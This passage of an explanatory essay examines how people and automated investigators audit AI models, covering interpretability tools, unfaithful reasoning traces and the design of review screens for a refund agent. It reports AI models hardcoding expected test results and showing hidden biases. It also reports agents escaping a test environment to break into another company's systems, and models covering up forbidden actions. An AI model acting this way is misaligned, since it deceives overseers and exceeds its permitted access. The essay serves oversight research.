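In text completion, the model continues a piece of plain text outside the usual chat format. This added more than 22 percentage points when a helper model wrote a varied set of prompts and ran them all, but nothing when the investigator had to write and run the prompts itself. The investigator never used this plain version in two thirds of the runs where it was available. Both versions gave access to the same kind of information, so the difference came from how the tool packaged the work. Part of the gain may come from trying more prompts.

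While developing the tools, Sheshadri and colleagues checked whether the outputs contained useful evidence about the hidden behaviour. Tools that passed this check often failed to help the investigator, a problem the researchers call a "tool-to-agent gap".

The tool sometimes distracted the investigator. Investigators that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those with no additional tool, and half of them used their questions to follow up on ideas from the summaries. They were much better at spotting models that defer to users who are wrong (41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without the summaries), but worse at spotting models that withhold information to protect animals (37 of 64, compared with 60). The airline pilots had similarly treated the computer's route as their default.

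In other runs, investigators had useful evidence but did not follow it up. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The sparse autoencoder showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue, but the investigators kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding.

A tool's clue could also lead investigators to the right answer. With chat alone, they recognised one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. With the sparse autoencoder, they saw features about regulation and criticism of government, asked the model about AI policy, and recognised the bias in 8 runs. Activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, raised this to 14.

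People may not have exactly these weaknesses. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents improve. A person might also notice the programming clue at once, or get bored long before the fiftieth transcript. The scoring was also lenient, because the investigator could make nine wrong guesses out of ten and had to name only what the model did. An investigator of the refund agent would succeed by reporting that it wrongly refuses some customers, even without finding out that it counts from the wrong date.

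### Planted faults and natural ones

Interpretability tools helped most on the models that were easiest to audit. These models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had been trained less strongly against confessing to it. Five tools that read or alter activations raised the average success rate on these models from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained more strongly against confessing, the same tools lowered the rate by three to four percentage points. Nobody knows which of these models a model with a real fault would resemble.

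Szablewski and colleagues examined this problem with 61 small models. They used seven training methods to plant harmless quirks, such as false beliefs about baking cakes or a fixation on submarines, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. How easily the tools found a quirk still depended strongly on how the model had acquired it. Quirks blended into a model's ordinary training were often harder to find than quirks added afterwards. Sparse autoencoders, which had reportedly done so well in 2025, produced little valid signal.

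A display's success in an auditing game therefore depends partly on how the organisers planted the behaviour. The same caution applies to *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which found that looking at individual neurons helps an auditor uncover hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* has also reported that the company's audits can catch a model trained to sabotage it, but that model was an overt saboteur.

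Karvonen and colleagues tested the displays on behaviour that nobody had planted. An AI predictor read a transcript and a proposed edit to the prompt, then estimated whether the edit would change the behaviour. This resembles the test of asking what would change if an input changed. Some predictors had only the transcript, while others could also consult a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle or text descriptions of the activations.

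None of the displays improved the predictions. This held for two target models and for predictors from three companies. The displays changed individual answers, but they misled the predictor or left out the relevant fact about as often as they helped.

The text descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour. But among the edits that changed the behaviour, the descriptions included a statement that the prompt detail caused the behaviour in only 0.6% of cases. This hardly matters for a planted quirk, which tends to show up as something foreign to the conversation, such as a secret word that appears nowhere in the prompt. The cause of a natural behaviour, however, is often a detail of the prompt, which the investigator can already see. For example, a description of the refund agent's activations might mention an order date and a late request, but both are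 already in the customer's file.

A fair objection to this test is that the predictors weren't allowed to change anything, whereas a person with access to the model would make the edit and look at the result. Displays are most valuable where no such experiment is possible, for example when a model may have suspected a test without saying so. Karvonen and colleagues accept this, but regard failure on the checkable cases as a bad sign for the cases that can't be checked. That reasoning seems sound, though a tool could be poor at detecting the influence of an input's name and still be good at detecting suspicion.

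### What investigators have when a real model misbehaves

Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to work mainly towards a full account of how neural networks operate. It now concentrates on work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months, including monitoring models and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. Anthropic already uses text translations of internal activity as the basis for monitors on its products, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a main defence. Google DeepMind's team made a similar move a year earlier, described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025).

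A monitor can be useful even if its descriptions are sometimes wrong, because it only has to direct people to the right transcript. Someone explaining a single incident, however, needs an accurate description of it. Lindsey expects more work explaining individual incidents, since AI systems have recently attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

In July 2026, agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI. According to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), their evidence was about 1,300 transcripts and a message board. They couldn't question the main model involved, and OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't either.

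They could therefore search and compare what the agents had written, but they couldn't change one detail and run the model again. In every auditing exercise, the organisers keep the model available so that investigators can run such tests. Keeping a working copy of the model after an incident might help investigators more than any improvement to the interface they use to read transcripts.

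## How far the lessons from forecasting carry over to AI review

Weather forecasters rarely have the trouble those investigators had in testing an explanation, because they can soon compare the forecast with the actual weather. This is one of several reasons to be careful about applying the history of grid editing to AI. Forecasting supports a lesson about AI review only if both kinds of work share whatever produced the lesson.

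### Matching the parts

| Forecasting | AI review | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | The model's output | Well, though a forecaster can usually compare several models |
| Grid edits | Corrected outputs | Well, since either can remove an error without explaining it |
| Automated first drafts | Automatic approval | Partly, since forecasters can revise a draft but an approved action may be irreversible |
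| Shift briefings | Recorded reasons | Partly, since a colleague can answer questions and a note can't |
| Forecast verification | Later feedback on decisions | Poorly, since many wrong decisions never come to light |

A forecaster also has to understand two things, the atmosphere and the guidance. Snellman and most later critics worried about forecasters' understanding of the atmosphere. The equivalent worry in the refund shop is that reviewers will forget how to decide a refund. Deciding a refund isn't hard, but the worry is much more serious in medicine or programming, where reviewers take years to build their expertise.

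Understanding why the agent decides as it does is more like knowing the guidance's biases. The forecasting evidence on this is thinner, and the studies of Neborough and the Navy forecasters don't show how grid editing affected knowledge of those biases.

The Australian experience with automated drafts offers a more practical lesson. Just and Foley report that meteorologists in New South Wales first compared forecasters' grids for days 5 to 7 with what the standard process would have produced, and found no obvious loss of quality. Forecasters in other offices had assumed the blended guidance was poor, and later verification gave them a better idea of its quality. The refund shop could run a similar comparison by having the agent and staff separately decide the same 1,000 requests before it stops reviewing the agent's decisions.

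Just and Foley also found that the way managers introduced the change affected how staff responded. The American team responded to forecasters' feedback and gained their trust, while the more top-down Australian approach left staff less engaged. This finding isn't specific to weather forecasting, so it probably applies to AI review as well.

### Theory and feedback

Forecasters can use physics to question a weather model's output. The model calculates the afternoon's weather from its winds and pressures at noon, so a forecaster who doubts the afternoon temperature can look for the front that caused it. In *Avoiding AI Autopilot*, a conference talk on applying AI to forecasting, Roebber (2019) proposed building forecasters' confidence by interpreting the output physically and running different scenarios. The talk's summary presents this as a way to address the loss of forecasting skill but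 doesn't report a test of it.

Forecasters can use physics to help explain a weather model's errors, but reviewers have no comparable theory of why a language model misreads a refund policy. AI weather models are harder to explain with physics than traditional ones, so forecasting is becoming more like AI review in this respect.

Feedback is the other big difference. A forecaster learns tomorrow's temperature whatever the forecast was, but a refund reviewer hears mainly from people with a reason to complain. If a quarter of the 40 wrongly refused customers complained, the shop would learn of ten errors. If the agent had instead paid 40 people who weren't entitled to a refund, the shop would probably have heard from none of them. Complaints also take time to arrive, and someone has to decide whether each one is justified.

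### Stated reasons that may not be the real ones

Unlike a weather model, an AI agent can explain itself in plain English. If its explanations were faithful, meaning they described the factors that drove the output, they would make up for much of the missing theory.

To test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer, researchers often add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that an expert favours answer B. If the model switches to B, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. Chen and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a similar test on 12 models that anyone can download and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%.

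Which text the reviewer sees also matters. Young's keyword search found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' thinking text but only 28.6% of their final answers. A review tool that shows only the final answer could therefore hide the most useful evidence. But the exact rates are uncertain, because three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

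Hints in exam questions are artificial. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested decisions much more like the refund agent's, including loan approvals. They made two versions of each application that differed in one respect and compared the model's decisions. In one pair, only a sentence about the applicant's religion differed. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one version, citing the applicant's debts, and approved the other, saying that good credit outweighed the same debts.

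Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It mentioned religion in its reasoning in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. A reviewer who read either trace alone would see a sensible financial argument.

These results also show why one comparison isn't enough. A gap of 3.7 points is a net difference of about 92 approvals. The published significance level implies that roughly 350 decisions changed in all, about 220 in one direction and 130 in the other. A reviewer who tried a single pair would most likely see no change, and any change they did see would go against the overall pattern more than a third of the time.

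An agent can also state the right rule and then fail to follow it. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had AI agents play poker in a simulator that supplied a correct action for every decision. In about a third of Claude Haiku's interpretable errors, the agent estimated its inputs correctly but reached a conclusion that contradicted the rule it had just restated. Similarly, the refund agent could write "30 days from delivery" and still refuse a valid request.

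When Haiku misapplied its rule, it erred on the cautious side 99.5% of the time. Instructing it to apply the rule mechanically cut these errors from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%. A person could learn to predict and even reduce this tendency without a faithful account of the agent's reasoning.

Sometimes a model arranges its written working to fit the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a model that received a hint that the answer was 4 and worked backwards to produce an intermediate value of 0.8 that would lead to 4. Other models make a mistake in their written working but still give the right answer without mentioning a correction.

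### Why closer reading may not help

A reviewer might hope to find the decisive step by reading the trace carefully. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much each step mattered by restarting a model 50 times from each point in its reasoning:

importance of a step = chance of reaching the final answer after the step − chance before it

In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, but this didn't change its chance of reaching its final answer. Later it wrote that the error might be in the position of point A, which raised the chance from about 52% to 94%, so the step's importance was 0.42. The two remarks look equally important on the page. AI judges that read such traces picked out the important steps better than a simple baseline, but fell well short of what was possible. Most of the results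 come from small models solving maths problems.

People had even more trouble in a different test. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) showed 80 people a model's reasoning and asked which of four earlier sentences would change a later one if removed. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and taking longer over a question didn't help.

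In one question, a boy runs several 60-metre sprints. The model's sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters" depended on an earlier remark about breaking the problem down step by step, not on the sentence that gave the distance. The test is demanding because removing a remark may change the wording or order of what follows without changing the answer. People's errors on it show that they misjudge how the sentences depend on one another, but not that they would fail to predict the model's decisions.

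Traces can be useful even when they aren't fully faithful. Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that such traces may still be informative enough for monitoring, and Du and colleagues cite evidence that reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to perform well. A reviewer can treat a stated reason as a hypothesis and test it. *Position* (2026), a paper on making language models more consistent, describes a test that changes the factor the model called decisive and checks whether its behaviour on both versions matches what its reasoning implies.

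### Models that change before people learn them

The Norwegian forecasters wanted at least 6 to 12 months to get to know a new AI weather model. In March 2026, the three AI models that Young classed as current flagships had all come out within about six months. If a company replaced its agent every six months, reviewers who needed six months to learn about each version would finish just as it was retired.

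A reviewer who has learned how far to trust one model's reasoning traces could be badly wrong about another's. In the experiment by Levy and colleagues, people were right 37.8% of the time about DeepSeek-R1's reasoning but only 20.9% of the time about Qwen3's.

Some knowledge should last longer. If the refund shop's instructions are ambiguous about which date to use, a new model may make the same mistake as the old one. But it may also use the right date, and a reviewer who still expects the old mistake will then look for errors in the wrong place. The shop could save the 40 wrongly refused requests, along with copies with one date changed, and run them through every new model. This would show within minutes whether the old explanation still held, but it wouldn't show what new faults had appeared.

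### The dispute over reviewing less

One side of this dispute holds that people should review fewer outputs and save their attention for hard cases. The Australian drafts were about as good as the forecasts people edited, and Anthropic's automated check caught far more dangerous commands than the testers. The testers also caught fewer of them later in a session, so asking people for more approvals may lead them to check each one less carefully.

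The other side holds that judgement depends on practice, which routine work provides. Its best evidence is that the AI users in Shen and Tamkin's study scored lower on the quiz. The drop in adenoma detection at the Polish clinics also supports this view, though less securely. Mitchell and colleagues draw on similar research to argue that "oversight degrades the overseer".

One objection is that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines. One reply is that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise while a plan is under way. Another is that agents are improving too fast for people to catch up. The first reply explains why overseeing agents is harder than judging search results, but not why people couldn't learn to do it. The second is stronger, because a reviewer's knowledge can quickly go out of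 date.

Much depends on what people do with the time they save. Just and Foley want forecasters to spend it on dangerous weather and on advising the public, but they don't measure whether forecasters' judgement improved. Reviewers who check fewer cases have more time to investigate errors, but they also find fewer of them. A reviewer at the refund shop would need to find at least two of the wrong refusals to compare them, and cutting the random sample from 100 requests to 40 would lower the chance of that from about 91% to 48%.

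Choosing cases well can offset this. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 decisions are refusals. A random sample of 40 refusals would contain eight errors on average, twice as many as a random sample of 100 from all the decisions. But a reviewer who looked only at refusals would miss any payment the agent should have refused.

The two sides are partly talking about different work. People get little practice from clicking "approve" on nearly every command, so removing those prompts probably weakens their skills very little. They do get practice from deciding a whole case or working out the cause of an error. Mitchell and colleagues themselves suggest both automated checks before human review and regular exercises in which people do the underlying task without AI. That combination seems sensible, but nobody knows how many exercises would be enough.

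### Two screens for the refund agent

The first screen is for correcting decisions. It shows one request at a time, with the order date, delivery date, refund policy and agent's decision side by side, and has buttons to accept or change the decision. A reviewer might need a minute per request, so 100 requests would take 100 minutes.

The second screen, which is for finding causes, initially hides the agent's decision. For a sample of requests, the reviewer records what the decision should be and, separately, what the agent will decide. For the customer who ordered 35 days ago and received the parcel 20 days ago, a reviewer who doesn't know about the fault would answer "refund" to both. The screen then shows that the agent refused because the request was "outside the 30-day window". This reason sounds complete, but the reviewer can't tell from it when the 30 days began.

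The reviewer marks the error but doesn't correct it yet. A group in one of Faas and colleagues' workshops also separated finding errors from fixing them. The screen lists the wrong refusals in a table, and the reviewer sorts them by features they might share, such as delivery time, product or the wording of the request.

Next, the reviewer reruns the request three times:

1. With nothing changed, the agent refuses again, so the first refusal probably wasn't a fluke.
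2. With only the order date changed, to 25 days ago, the agent pays.
3. With only the delivery date changed, to five days ago, the agent refuses.

This points to the order date, and trying the same changes on a few other customers would make the diagnosis more reliable. A handful of reruns is enough for a strong effect like this one, but detecting a weak preference like the one in the loan decisions would take hundreds or thousands, which software would have to run.

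Finally, the reviewer writes down the suspected cause and what would disprove it. A colleague independently decides 20 of the same requests, and the reviewer later sees a score for both their own decisions and their predictions of the agent's behaviour.

In the table below, "tested" means researchers have tried the feature with people checking AI output, and "tested elsewhere" means the evidence comes from other work or from automated investigators. The times are rough guesses for a batch of 100 requests, in addition to the basic 100 minutes.

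| Feature | Evidence | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and dates beside the decision | Tested elsewhere: similar displays helped nuclear plant operators | None |
| Reviewer's own decision before the reveal | Tested: made radiologists more independent, but not always more accurate | None |
| Prediction of the agent's decision before the reveal | Untested as a way of learning, though researchers use it to measure understanding | 20 × 15 seconds = 5 minutes |
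| Grouping by suspected cause | Untested for its effect on understanding | 5 minutes |
| Rerunning with one input changed | Tested elsewhere: automated investigators found causes this way | 3 × 2 minutes = 6 minutes |
| Recorded reasons | Tested elsewhere: writing discussions improved some student forecasts | 4 × 30 seconds = 2 minutes |
| Scored feedback | Tested elsewhere: comments on mistakes helped laboratory technologists | 20 minutes for the colleague, 5 for the reviewer |

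The extra work takes 43 minutes. In that time, a reviewer using the first screen could check 43 more requests and find about 1.7 more errors (43 × 0.04). If the second screen reveals the shared cause, the shop can correct the other 36. To deal with as many errors on average, the extra work has to reveal the cause in about one batch in 21 (36 ÷ 1.7 ≈ 21). This estimate leaves out the benefit to later batches, but it also assumes that nearly all the errors have one cause. Once the shop has fixed the date rule, the next fault may be rarer and harder to find.

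The shop could use the first screen for most batches and the second for one batch a week. It would have to set aside time for the second, because a reviewer with a queue to clear will probably choose the faster screen, much as most forecast offices preferred the grid editor to model interpretation.

### What overseers must be able to understand

Mitchell and colleagues don't think better screens can solve the problem alone. They group their proposals into six kinds:

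- friction that makes people think before they approve
- careful choice of which decisions need approval
- monitoring of how well people review
- training and exercises
- breaks and rotations
- roles that reward scrutiny

The first three could be part of a review tool. For example, a tool could ask the reviewer what assumption an approval rests on, or plant a known error to see whether the reviewer catches it. It could also track whether reviewers spend less time on each case or stop asking for more information. The paper warns that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may start trying to score well on whatever is measured. If an employer counts questions, for instance, people may ask many pointless ones.

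The paper draws these proposals largely from research on other kinds of work and doesn't test them together. But its emphasis on the employer fits the evidence from Robodebt, where targets discouraged proper review.

The EU's AI Act deals with some of the same needs. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, providers must design high-risk systems, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can oversee them effectively. The two sources compare as follows:

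| What the overseer needs | Article 14 | Mitchell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the system | Its relevant capacities and limitations | What kinds of error to expect |
| Knowledge of the current run | Enough to monitor it and detect anomalies | The agent's goals, plan, current state and earlier actions |
| Judgement of outputs | Correct interpretation | A task expert's assessment, with foresight of the consequences |
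| Self-knowledge | Awareness of the tendency to over-rely on AI | Recognition of fatigue and lapses in scrutiny |
| Power to act | To disregard, override or reverse an output, or stop the system | To approve, refuse or intervene |
| Evidence that oversight works | No test of the individual reviewer | Planted errors, audits and changes in reviewing behaviour |

The article requires providers to enable understanding, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, but it doesn't require proof that any reviewer has achieved it. A refund reviewer could know one of the agent's limitations, that it sometimes refuses valid requests, without knowing that it counts from the wrong date. Mitchell and colleagues go further by measuring whether people catch errors, but a reviewer could catch every planted error and still be unable to predict the agent's next decision. Neither source requires reviewers to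 have a causal mental model in that sense.

The requirements don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety laws. One reason for the delay was that technical standards weren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had come out by then.

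An ordinary shop's refund agent would probably fall outside Article 14. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, lists biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services among the fields in Annex III. A hiring tool could therefore fall under the article. If it was on the market before December 2027, though, the rules would generally apply only after a significant change to its design. Replacing the underlying model might count as such a change. Article 14 would then start to apply just as the reviewers' knowledge of the old model went out of date.
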